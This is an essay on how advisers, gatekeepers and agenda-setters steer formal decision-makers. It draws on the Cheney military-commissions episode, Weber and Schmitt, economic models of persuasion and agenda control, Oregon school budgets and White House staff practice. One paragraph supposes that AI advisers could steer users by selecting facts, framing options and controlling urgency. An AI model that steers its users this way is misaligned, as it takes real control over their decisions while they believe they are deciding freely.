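# Advisers and gatekeepers who hold power over the people who formally decide

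## What does it mean for an adviser to hold power over the person who decides?

People who govern, command or judge rely on what others tell them. A president reads summaries that staff wrote, and a minister chooses among options that officials drafted. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have long studied how much control this dependence gives people who have no right to make the decision themselves. Most of their cases involve courtiers, chiefs of staff, senior civil servants and intelligence chiefs. The same question now arises about AI systems that inform and advise.

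On 13 November 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney took a four-page draft military order to his weekly lunch with President George W. Bush. Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, had written it in secret. After lunch the draft changed hands four times in less than an hour, with instructions to bypass staff review, and Bush signed it in the Oval Office without sitting down. The order denied foreign terrorism suspects in American custody access to any court and provided that any trial would be before a closed military commission. Becker and Gellman (2007), who reconstructed the day for the *Washington Post*, report that Secretary of State Colin Powell learned of the order from CNN. Powell and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had thought an interagency group under Pierre Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes, was still working on the matter.

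Only Bush could sign the order creating the military commissions. The vice presidency carries almost no formal authority of its own, yet Cheney determined the order's wording, its timing and who was kept from seeing the draft. Pfiffner (2008), in *Policy Making in the Bush White House*, gives the same account but takes most of the day's details from Becker and Gellman, so the two accounts are not independent. He adds that the Supreme Court struck the commissions down because the administration had not set them up in accordance with American law or the military's own legal code.

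### Formal and real authority

The principal is the person or body with the recognised right to decide. In this case that is Bush, but it could also be a minister, a judge or someone asking a chatbot whether to sign a lease. An adviser is any human or AI that gives the principal information, analysis or recommendations but has no right to decide. A gatekeeper controls which people, papers or facts reach the principal. Many gatekeepers also advise, as Cheney did, but a secretary who only keeps the diary can be a gatekeeper without giving any advice.

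The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, supplied the usual names for the two kinds of authority that were separated at that lunch. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority, or de facto power, is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors that they barely control, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. They attribute the gap to unequal information. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but a principal who knows much less will usually approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, as long as the two do not want very different things.

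Formal authority is still worth having, because a principal who becomes informed can use it at once. Bush, for example, eventually took charge of the question of military commissions.

### A test for power

An adviser has power over a decision if the principal would have decided differently had the adviser wanted or believed something else, even with the same facts. The decision then depends on the adviser and not only on the facts. Showing that the advice made a difference is not enough, because any adviser worth having changes decisions. If a general calls off a landing because a forecaster reports a storm, the forecaster was useful, but any competent forecaster would have made the same report, whatever he hoped the general would do. The general's decision depended on the weather.

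An adviser has power over the person who decides, the principal, to the degree that the adviser can get the principal to act as the principal otherwise would not. This adapts the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Sociologists often prefer Max Weber's definition, the chance of realising one's own will even when others resist. Who Rules America?'s *Studying Power* presents both. Dahl's suits advisers better, because a principal who never hears of an option will not resist losing it.

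The test excludes the adviser who simply agrees with the leader. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss the proposal that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, not powerful. An aide who favours whatever the leader was going to do anyway is lucky in this sense. An aide who adjusts advice to fit what the leader seems to want is roughly as lucky, except that in this case the leader influences the aide.

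It also leaves out advisers who have rank and expertise and are heard, but do not change the decision. In January 2007 Bush announced that he would send about 20,000 more troops to Iraq. Pfiffner notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Rice (by then secretary of state), the American commander in Iraq and his superior at Central Command all favoured something else. Bush listened to a range of views from inside and outside the government, then did what he had already intended to do.

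If two aides would each have held back the same report, changing one aide's mind would not change the outcome, even though the two together determined it. The test then has to cover the staff as a group. Because the test covers beliefs as well as wants, an honest adviser who is badly wrong can still count as holding power. The principal's decision has followed the adviser's error, and the principal may be no better able to notice an honest mistake than a deliberate slant. Some people would rather not call this power, since nobody was trying to get anything.

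We can only make a judgement about what would have happened in November 2001 with a different vice president. If Cheney had been willing to wait for Prosper's group, Bush would very likely not have signed an order on the 13th, and Powell, Rice and the military's lawyers would probably have commented on the text. So Cheney seems clearly to have had power over the order's timing and terms. It is much less clear whether Bush would have chosen military commissions anyway, because they were already among the options under review and his own instinct was to be tough. Becker and Gellman, who drew on interviews with more than 200 people, reject the popular picture of Cheney as a shadow president. They write that Bush set his own course, and not always in the direction Cheney preferred. They could not find out what the two men said to each other in private, which they call a vital unknown in judging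 Cheney's influence.

### Weber's amateur

Aghion and Tirole trace their approach to Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of modern officialdom in the early twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber describes a political master facing a trained official as a "dilettante" facing an "expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a people with the right to hold referendums and remove officials, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary monarch. All of these masters have the right to command, but they lack the official's training and daily experience of the work.

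Officials then widen the gap by hiding what they know and what they intend. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he thought officials extended it far beyond such fields out of an interest in power. He called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention. Prussia's published statistics, he wrote, generally included only what could not harm the officials' plans. Officials also resist when a parliament seeks information from its own experts or from interest groups, because a parliament is weaker when it is badly informed.

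In Weber's view, an absolute monarch is the ruler most helpless before experts, even though he has the most formal authority, because he depends on them alone for information. A constitutional king hears public criticism of his officials and can use it to check what they tell him. The Russian czar relied on his ministries alone for information, and they fought one another by sending him long memoranda that he could not judge.

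Weber left open whether officials' power was growing, and he did not conclude that they always rule. In the 1968 English edition of *Economy and Society*, which contains the same text in another translation, he warns against inferring power from indispensability, since slave economies depended on slaves who held no power. He also noted that a monarch could replace a troublesome official with one of the many people waiting for promotion. Only officials with their own wealth or social standing could risk being replaced. Weber relies on historical examples and argument, and does not measure how often the amateur loses to the official.

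### Schmitt's antechamber

Weber attributed officials' power to their knowledge, whereas Carl Schmitt emphasized access to the ruler. Schmitt was a German jurist who sided with the Nazis after 1933, defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings of political opponents and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, came to be seen as the regime's "Crown Jurist". In *Dialogue on Power and on Access to the Powerful* (1954), he argues that even the most absolute ruler has to act on reports and can take in only a small part of the information that arrives each day. Anyone who supplies that part, whether a minister or a valet, therefore already shares in the ruler's power.

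So an antechamber forms around every seat of power, with a corridor that leads to the ruler's ear. Ministers, ambassadors, confessors, doctors, secretaries and mistresses wait there. The more power one person holds, the harder they fight over the corridor, and the more isolated the ruler becomes, since in the end only those who control access can reach him. Rulers who have noticed this and tried to get round their advisers have only found new people to depend on. Frederick the Great of Prussia grew so distrustful in old age that he spoke openly only with his valet, who became influential as a result. Schmitt agrees that good institutions can and should curb the abuses, but he denies that any institution could eliminate the antechamber.

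Schmitt's main historical example is the resignation of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, in March 1890. Bismarck and the young Kaiser Wilhelm II disagreed about a good deal of policy, but Schmitt reads the resignation letter as mainly a dispute about information. Bismarck claimed the right to see anyone he liked, while denying the Kaiser the right to hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was present. Weber had drawn on the same quarrel. He wrote that under constitutional government all business had to pass through the prime minister before it reached the monarch, and that Wilhelm attacked this principle but soon had to give way. Together, the two accounts suggest that a ruler may find it easier to remove a particular gatekeeper than to govern without one.

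Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, connects Schmitt's dialogue with his interrogations at Nuremberg and reads it as partly a self-defence: if power belongs to those with access, a scholar without access bears little blame. The speaker who stands for Schmitt opens by counting himself among the powerless, and Hitler is never named in the dialogue. Such a motive wouldn't make Schmitt's description wrong, and Grimaldi himself thinks it acute. But the description goes too far in treating access as power. By the counterfactual test, a messenger who passes on every report unaltered has access but no power. Access gives someone the opportunity to influence a decision, and whether they used it has to be established case by case.

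### Four channels

Advisers and officials can bend a decision in at least four ways, which often occur together.

An adviser can hold power by selecting which facts the decision-maker sees. Cheney received a private intelligence briefing before 7 a.m., often picked out matters to bring to Bush's attention, and then sat in on the president's own briefing an hour later. An adviser can influence decisions this way without lying, because the decision-maker draws sensible conclusions from the facts presented and has no particular reason to wonder what is missing.

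An adviser can influence even a principal who has the facts by framing the options. In January 2002, when Powell wanted Bush to apply the Geneva Conventions to prisoners from Afghanistan, a memo opposing him went to Bush under the name of the president's counsel, Alberto Gonzales. The memo presented Powell's position as a demand for athletic gear and commissary privileges for terrorists. One of Powell's lawyers said that Powell had in fact asked for a review of each prisoner's status and expected few to qualify as prisoners of war. A White House lawyer told Becker and Gellman that Cheney's counsel, David Addington, had written the memo, so if Bush then asked Cheney for a second opinion, he was consulting the office that had produced it.

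Advisers who control access and timing can decide who gets heard before it is too late. Three days before Bush signed the commissions order, Attorney General John Ashcroft went to the White House to object to it. He found Cheney in the room and did not get to see Bush. A disputed case from August 1963 concerns timing. Officials had drafted a cable to the American ambassador in Saigon that raised the possibility of abandoning South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. The covering message to President Kennedy, preserved in State Department records, urged sending the cable that night and suggested he reply if he wished to comment or hold it up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Vietnam "Coup Cable"* says the drafters won over senior officials by giving the impression that Kennedy had already approved the cable, and that Kennedy approved it after hearing that those officials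 had signed off. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, rejects the claim that officials bypassed the president. It concludes from tapes and records of that month's meetings that officials in Washington acted in unison.

The last channel of power is carrying out the decision after the principal has made it. Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but by Weber's account his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. In March 2003 Bush agreed with his military planners that Iraq's army was essential to security after the invasion. In May Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, disbanded the army, and Pfiffner finds no deliberate decision by the president to change course. Unlike a pure adviser, Bremer held delegated authority.

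An AI system that only answers questions cannot use this last channel, since it carries nothing out. It can still select facts and frame options, and it gains some control over access and timing wherever people let it sort their messages or tell them what is urgent. Its users remain free to ignore it. On one view, that freedom keeps them in charge. On the other, it may not, because Weber's monarchs were also free to ignore their officials and still depended on them. Both sides can agree that people still make the decision when an AI only informs them, but they disagree about whether those people also keep the power.

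## How can someone who controls only information steer a free decision-maker?

Economists and political scientists have modelled how far an adviser can sway a decision-maker who may reject any advice, knows what the adviser wants and reasons without error. Their models leave out flattery, fear and fatigue, so any remaining influence comes from what the adviser knows or from the options available. Few real offices meet these assumptions.

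### A principal who has not studied the options

Aghion and Tirole put their distinction between formal and real authority into a simple model. A principal and a subordinate, here the adviser, face at least three projects that look identical at the start. Some are so bad that choosing none is better than choosing blindly. The principal studies the projects and learns everything about them with probability E, and nothing otherwise. The adviser does the same with probability e. If the principal knows the projects, she picks her favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it.

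The adviser therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, his share is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The principal controls 20%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough, so nothing happens. She could veto any of his proposals, but when she is uninformed she expects to do better by approving than by doing nothing.

How much this costs her depends on congruence, which Aghion and Tirole write as α. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one. If her favourite project would bring her B, her expected return, before counting her own effort, is

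E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

With congruence (α) at 0.5, she gets 56% of B, and in 36% of all cases she approves a project that she would have turned down had she known more. With α at 0.9, she gets about 85% of B and makes such mistakes in about 7% of cases. Greater congruence therefore reduces her losses from the adviser's real authority, which he has in 72% of cases either way.

An adviser's trustworthiness may even increase his real authority. The principal gains (1 − αe) × B by studying the projects herself. With e at 0.9, that is 55% of B when α is 0.5 but only 19% when α is 0.9, so she has less reason to check a trustworthy adviser. The adviser then has more reason to work, since she will overrule him less often. Both effects increase his real authority without any deception.

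Overload works in the same direction. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, so E falls. Aghion and Tirole find that an organisation of the best size always leaves her overloaded, meaning that one more subordinate would cost more than he brought in if everyone else went on behaving as before. The overload is still worthwhile because subordinates work harder when they know she is too busy to overrule them. A promise to spend less time supervising wouldn't have the same effect, because they would expect her to break it.

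Urgency also favours the adviser. If the principal begins checking only when a proposal arrives, every day she spends on it delays the benefits, so she checks less when time is short. If her interests and the adviser's are aligned closely enough, she approves without checking at all. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An adviser with a project she would dislike might therefore submit it late, although the lateness could make her suspicious. Paying advisers for results also raises their real authority, since they work harder and she checks less. Several superiors who share the returns may each leave the checking to the others.

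The same reasoning gives officials a motive for the secrecy that Weber described. Suppose the adviser has material that would make the principal's own research easier. If he shares it, she is more likely to choose her favourite project, which gives him on average a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If he keeps it, he preserves his chance e of getting his own way. He therefore shares the material only if β is greater than e, so the more likely he is to know the answer himself, the less reason he has to help her find it.

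Much of this assumes that the adviser's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the projects would harm her and the adviser can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out, so her formal authority still protects her from the worst outcome. The model also covers only one decision at a time and leaves out reliance that grows with use. It is difficult to test because real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates understates her control, since they hold back proposals they expect her to reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at who gets courted in an organisation, which is close to what Schmitt saw in the antechamber.

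### Vague advice from an adviser with a known bias

Aghion and Tirole's principal has no better option than to approve or refuse. A principal who can choose any point on a scale has more room to correct for what the adviser wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this situation for "cheap talk", meaning messages that the adviser can send without penalty and the principal can't verify.

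In a simple example, a minister sets the budget for a programme whose true need is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 100 million. Only the agency running the programme knows the figure. The minister wants the budget to equal the need, and the agency wants 5 million more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wants. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case, and the agency's bias is 1/20 of the range.

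The agency can't credibly report the exact figure. If the minister took its reports at face value, it would add 5. If she learned to subtract 5, it would add 10. Rougher statements can survive, though. The most informative arrangement has three messages:

- "low" means a need below about 13 million, and the minister sets a budget of about 7
- "medium" means a need between 13 and 47, and she sets 30
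- "high" means a need above 47, and she sets about 73.

The boundaries fall where the agency is indifferent. If the true need is 13.3, the agency would like 18.3, which is halfway between the budgets it would get by reporting "low" and "medium". Below a need of 13.3 it prefers to report "low", and above it "medium", so it has no reason to lie.

For a bias b, the maximum number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 1/20, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so three is the limit. With b at 1/4, even two messages give exactly 1, which is too much, so an agency that always wanted 25 million more could tell the minister nothing she ought to believe. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model compares this to a firm asking a job applicant how good an employee he is. Every applicant would say "good", so the answer carries no information.

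Of these models, this one gives the most support to the view that leaders stay in charge. The minister's budgets average 50 million, exactly the average need, so the agency's bias doesn't raise average spending. But because the minister keeps the final say, the bias means she gets less detailed information, which leaves both sides worse off. Her typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is about 12.6 million, compared with 28.9 million if she had no advice. If she let the agency set the budget, she would miss by only 5 million every time. Even with a bias of 25 million, she would miss by less if she handed the decision over than if she kept it and learned nothing.

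The minister is protected only if she knows the agency's bias. If she wrongly believes the agency wants what she wants, it adds 5 million to every report and gets its preferred budget each time. The model also does not guarantee that the two sides will reach the three-message arrangement, because it is equally stable for the agency to send meaningless reports and the minister to ignore them. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that the most detailed arrangement is best for both sides, judged before the agency learns the facts, and that the minister does better under it when their goals are closer.

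### Choosing what to investigate

The minister distrusts what the agency says because the agency already knows the truth when it speaks. An adviser who chooses how to look for the truth, but must report what turns up, can do much better. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

A judge and a prosecutor both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law then obliges him to report the full result.

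With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is too low to convict. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 defendants out of 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent, which is another 30 people. If q is the share of innocent defendants flagged, the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which is exactly one half when q = 3/7. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. If she didn't, the prosecutor could flag slightly fewer innocent people, and she would strictly prefer to convict.

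| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Cases the judge gets right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge is right only as often as if she had heard nothing. She no longer acquits the guilty, but she now convicts an equal number of innocent people, and the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation. He hasn't lied, and she knows exactly what he designed and why. A principal who reasons this well never does worse than she would with no prosecutor at all, but the judge gets 30 more cases wrong in every hundred than she would with an honest investigation.

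This result requires the prosecutor to commit to a method of investigation before he knows what it will find. The judge must also know the method, and he must be unable to misreport what it finds. If he could word his report after learning the truth, he would report guilt every time, and she would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable in some real settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register the design of a drug trial before enrolling patients. They also show that letting the prosecutor withhold results doesn't change the outcome, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he does tell her. No other way of communicating with her would raise his conviction rate above 60%.

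The prosecutor also needs to know how sure the judge must be before she convicts. If she required 90% certainty, his best investigation would win convictions in only a third of cases, barely more than one that always revealed the truth. Robertson extends the example to a judge who minds convicting the innocent more than acquitting the guilty, and finds that the prosecutor's success depends on knowing precisely how much more. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) instead studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is.

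An aide who chooses which experts to consult or which studies to commission is in much the same position as the prosecutor, as long as the principal can see how the aide chose, but often she can't. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of lobbying suggests that this difference matters. In their model, a lobbyist who wants to influence a rational politician funds either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow's explanations include that the audience isn't fully rational and that lobbyists can distort the results afterwards. Either would give an adviser more influence than the prosecutor has.

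### Take it or leave it

An adviser may also gain power when nobody is hiding anything. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a public budget to voters. The voters can accept or reject the proposal, but they can't amend it or put forward their own. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The official wants as large a budget as possible and knows what the voters want.

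Suppose a single decider prefers a budget of 50 and dislikes going over it as much as falling short by the same amount. If the fallback is 20, rejecting the official's proposal leaves her 30 short, so the official can get almost 80. At exactly 80 she is indifferent, which Romer and Rosenthal count as a yes. For any fallback f below 50, the limit is 2 × 50 − f, so the official can get 100 if the fallback is 0 but only 60 if it is 40. If the fallback is 50 or more, the official can do no better than leave it alone.

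So a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved, although the old bridge's condition should have no bearing on the size of the new one. They also thought that "zero-base" budgeting, which Congress was then considering as a way to cut spending, might strengthen the agencies. An agency can make Congress afraid to reject its proposal if rejection would leave the agency with no budget.

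Most advisers have no such legal monopoly. A president who dislikes every option in a memo can send it back and ask for others. The model applies to an adviser only to the extent that the principal doesn't know other options exist or has no time to have them developed. Her choice also depends on what she believes will happen if she does nothing, and that belief may come from the same adviser.

### Oregon's school budgets

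Oregon's school districts provided a way to test the model. State law let each district raise a certain amount without a vote and required voters' approval for anything above it. That amount grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. Bases varied widely, many were at or near zero, and no current official could change them. If the middle voter's wishes settled the budget, the base should not affect it. If officials were exploiting the fallback, districts with a low base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a higher one.

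Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, review the results and add their own. The fallback and voters' preferences together explained spending significantly better than preferences alone. Officials had the most influence where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. The threat of closure was real, because in a few districts a failed vote had closed the schools for several months.

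The officials also gained from the voters' ignorance, even though the figures they put to the vote were real. State aid formed part of the fallback, but voters seemed largely unaware of it, so they believed that a "no" vote would leave the schools with less money than it really would. Their position was close to that of a principal whose adviser describes what will happen if she does nothing.

However, the officials were far from all-powerful. An official who knew exactly what voters wanted would ask for the most that could pass, and every proposal would narrowly succeed. Of the 111 districts in the sample that voted in 1971, only 69 passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and 4 needed four. Some of the defeats may have been deliberate, since it makes sense for an official who can try again to start high and come down. Others were probably mistakes,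 and Ladha and colleagues found no sign that officials learned from a defeat when they set the next figure.

*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, also finds that large districts used low fallbacks to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year and found that the large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while the small ones proposed something close to what the middle voter wanted. The model's assumption about what officials want therefore seems to fit some of them much better than others. All of these studies infer influence from patterns in spending and votes, so they can't rule out other differences between districts as well as an experiment could.

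### The flying club

Levine and Plott (1975) ran experiments, but began with a real decision. They belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Knowing roughly what the members wanted, they drew up an agenda that split the choice into a series of questions, each of which eliminated some possible fleets. They designed the sequence to lead to the fleet they favoured, and the club chose it.

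A smaller, hypothetical club shows how this can happen. Its five members must choose between all large planes, all small planes and a mixture. Two want large planes, then the mixture, then small ones. Two want small planes, then the mixture, then large ones. The fifth wants the mixture, then large planes, then small ones. In a vote between two options, the mixture would beat either of the others by three to two. But the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, and everyone votes for the answer that keeps their favourite available. Four members vote yes, which removes the mixture, and large planes then beat small ones by three to two. Had the chair first asked whether to buy only large planes, three members would have voted no and the mixture would have won. To steer the result, the chair needs only to know the members' preferences and write the questions.

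Levine and Plott's theory allows for members who vote in other ways, for example to eliminate the group of options that contains their least favourite, or to keep the group that looks best on average. In the laboratory, they fixed volunteers' preferences by promising them different amounts of money depending on which option their group chose, then varied the agenda. Groups with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas, mostly the options those agendas were meant to produce.

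The laboratory results are stronger evidence than the flying club, which is only one case and had the experimenters taking part. Members who know each other's preferences can resist the influence by working out where a question leads and voting against their immediate favourite to prevent that outcome. A single principal who never rules out her favourite option will end up with it whatever the order of the questions. This kind of agenda control is therefore more of a danger to cabinets and committees than to a president deciding alone, unless someone removes an option before she sees it.

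### What the decider can do

Aghion and Tirole's principal can take back real authority by learning more herself. She could handle fewer matters, allow more time or start looking into a question before the recommendation arrives. But if she checks more, the adviser works less. If she raises E from 0.2 to 0.5 and he lowers e from 0.9 to 0.6, his real authority drops from 72% of cases to 30%. With congruence at 0.5, her return rises from 56% to 65% of B, before counting her extra effort. With congruence at 0.9, it falls from about 85% to 77%. The more closely the adviser's interests match hers, the more likely she is to lose by taking back control. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on matters important to her.

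Crawford and Sobel's results imply that a principal does better with an adviser who wants nearly the same thing. If the agency's bias fell from 5 million to 2.5 million, it could send the minister four distinct messages instead of three. She could also let the agency spend what it liked up to a ceiling. With a bias of 5 million, the best ceiling is 95 million. Setting this ceiling works better for her than hearing the agency's advice and then deciding, but only if the agency believes that she won't interfere below it.

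The judge's best defence is an independent source of information. When the prosecutor's investigation points to guilt, she has equally good reason to convict and to acquit, so even a weak clue from elsewhere is useful. If she had an independent test that was right 60% of the time and used it on the 60 flagged defendants, she would decide 76 cases in 100 correctly instead of 70. A prosecutor who expected this would design a different investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point out that a judge who could bind herself in advance might promise to acquit everyone unless the investigation left no doubt. The prosecutor would then run a perfect investigation, because 30 convictions are better for him than none. But the judge would find it hard to keep that promise when a defendant was very probably guilty.

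A committee in the flying club's position can ask to see every option before voting on any, and can insist on setting the order of the questions itself. Other people could compete with a monopoly proposer for the right to make proposals, but Romer and Rosenthal leave open whether that would remove the proposer's power or only reduce it. They argue more confidently that, for important areas of public spending, a fallback above zero would control the budget better than a fallback of zero, as long as the agencies still write the proposals. In the example, the most the official can get falls from 80 to 60 when the fallback rises from 20 to 40.

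Oregon later raised its fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation, if voters rejected a proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the change made it much harder for officials to use the fallback as a threat. A principal facing an adviser's single urgent recommendation can similarly make waiting tolerable, for instance with a temporary measure while someone else works out the alternatives.

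## How do chiefs of staff and national security advisers control what a leader sees?

Several people have usually shaped a recommendation by the time it reaches a president. Most papers that need the president's decision pass through a small White House office run by the staff secretary, a post that dates from 1953. *The Office of the Staff Secretary*, by Tenpas and Hult, draws on interviews with people who held the job under presidents from Richard Nixon to Barack Obama. James Cicconi, who was staff secretary to George H. W. Bush, estimated that he made 100 significant decisions a day and said that the chief of staff never overruled him in two years.

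### The route of a decision paper

Procedures differ from one president to the next, but a policy office typically writes the first draft of a domestic paper, setting out the choices. Jerry Jones, staff secretary under Nixon and Gerald Ford, recalled drafts with four or five choices, some of which contained further choices. The drafter decides what counts as a choice and how to describe it. Cohen and Walcott, in *The Office of the Chief of Staff*, warn that staff are most tempted to push their own interests at this point. John Tuck, a deputy to one of Ronald Reagan's chiefs of staff, said that all the fights were over this kind of detail.

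The staff secretary then decides who else will read the draft. Jones started from a checklist of the usual readers, added anyone else the subject seemed to call for, and set a deadline, such as the close of business two days later. The president sometimes asked to hear from a particular person, but otherwise Jones had "almost total authority" over the list. He sent each idea to its "natural enemy". The Domestic Council's proposals went to the budget office, the Treasury's went to the Commerce Department, and anything that might undercut the party's leaders in Congress went to the president's congressional staff. Jones described his job as killing ideas. If an idea's opponents couldn't kill it, it was worth pursuing, and if the two sides still disagreed, the president heard both.

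This gives the president some of the independent information that the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example lacked, but it depends on the staff secretary choosing a capable critic. A staff secretary who left the best-informed critic off the list could help a bad idea win approval without changing the document. Senders sometimes try to limit the list themselves. When they did, Phillip Brady, another of Bush's staff secretaries, would phone them and ask whether the president might also want someone else's advice.

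Readers send their comments to the staff secretary and copy the drafter, who revises the paper. Cicconi checked whether the drafter had treated each comment fairly, and he could overrule a drafter whose explanation didn't satisfy him. He also noticed that people toned down their own objections. After a heated meeting of Cabinet members, he would receive a draft in which everyone seemed to agree, so he phoned the people he had heard arguing and told them to put their disagreement in the memo, which gave the president information he would otherwise have missed.

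Next, the staff secretary writes a cover memo listing who has seen the paper and what each of them recommends. One former staff secretary described reducing a six- or seven-page memo to a single small sheet. Nixon hated decision memos longer than a page, and Jones could add only a few sentences on top. A president who reads little beyond the cover memo relies on the staff secretary to explain the disagreement. Cicconi sometimes used his covering notes to tell Bush that a Cabinet member felt more strongly than the memo suggested, and that Bush might want to call him.

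The paper then goes into a folder. Jon Huntsman, one of Nixon's staff secretaries, colour-coded the folders by urgency, with red for anything that needed immediate action, and carried them to Nixon several times a day. Brady said he would hold back a long reflection on a distant problem while the president was overwhelmed by something like the Gulf War, even if this upset the office that had written it.

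Cicconi also learned when to give Bush a memo. He had a long one on strategy for the Middle East peace negotiations, which he thought was excellent. Bush would read and understand such a memo on a weekday, but on weekends at Camp David, the presidential retreat, he got up early and went through his papers alone on the porch. Memos sent there came back with extensive notes in the margins, and sometimes with a memo from Bush in reply. Cicconi timed delivery to help Bush think, but someone who wanted an argument to fail could deliver it on the busiest day of the week.

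Finally, the decision has to get back to the people who will carry it out. Huntsman had at most 48 hours to act on each question or instruction that Nixon wrote down, and he sent a second reminder to anyone who hadn't answered within hours. Bill Clinton's staff mostly trusted recipients to respond and accepted that a few matters would be forgotten. Jones insisted that the staff secretary only passed decisions along at this stage, since the policy offices were responsible for carrying them out. Lisa Brown, one of Obama's staff secretaries, said that once she had handled a type of routine matter with him, she didn't need to send him later versions and let a machine sign them.

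Nearly all of this evidence comes from the gatekeepers themselves, who usually call themselves honest brokers. They are more convincing about how much discretion they had than about how fairly they used it. Other people in the White House saw the job as a source of power. Mark Siegel, who worked for Jimmy Carter, recalled that Carter's aide Hamilton Jordan put his own man in the job because he understood that whoever controlled the paper would "control the presidency".

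### Adams, Haldeman and Regan

The chief of staff oversees this process and also controls who gets in to see the president. In *The President's Chief of Staff* (1993), Pfiffner argues that a modern president can't manage without one, but that a domineering one will almost certainly cause trouble. He counts four domineering chiefs up to that time, all of whom resigned under pressure. Three of them show different ways that tight control over access can go wrong.

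Sherman Adams served Dwight Eisenhower from 1953 to 1958. Cabinet members officially had direct access to the president, but Adams usually had the final say over who saw Eisenhower and which papers reached him. He said that people with legitimate and important business got in and others didn't, and that "I knew the difference." He also made Cabinet members settle their disputes before they reached the president, or let Adams settle them. Eisenhower wanted to be spared detail, and Adams had no clear policy preferences of his own, so there is little sign that he steered Eisenhower towards a programme.

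Adams made enemies by turning people away for years, often rudely. In 1958 the public learned that he had accepted gifts from a textile manufacturer, Bernard Goldfine, and had called federal agencies from the White House to ask about cases against Goldfine. Few of the people Adams had turned away came forward to defend him. Eisenhower said publicly that he needed Adams, but Adams still had to resign.

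H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's first chief of staff, set out to stop "end-running", in which someone with an agenda gets a private meeting with the president. Smithsonian Magazine's *How White House Chiefs of Staff Help Govern*, an interview with the journalist Chris Whipple, quotes his order that staff not allow it or do it themselves. When Cabinet members did meet Nixon, Haldeman sat in and took notes. Pfiffner writes that staff often presented the agenda to Nixon in a way that secured the outcome they wanted, not the one the visitor wanted.

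Nixon wanted to be left alone, disliked confronting people who disagreed with him, and preferred to decide from memos. An insider told Cohen and Walcott that Haldeman was faithfully carrying out Nixon's instructions. Haldeman sometimes delayed orders that Nixon gave in a temper, but nobody in the White House seriously questioned covering up the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Pfiffner thinks the staff system reinforced Nixon's worst tendencies and his isolation but did not cause the scandal. This suggests that a gatekeeper can fail a leader by doing what the leader asks.

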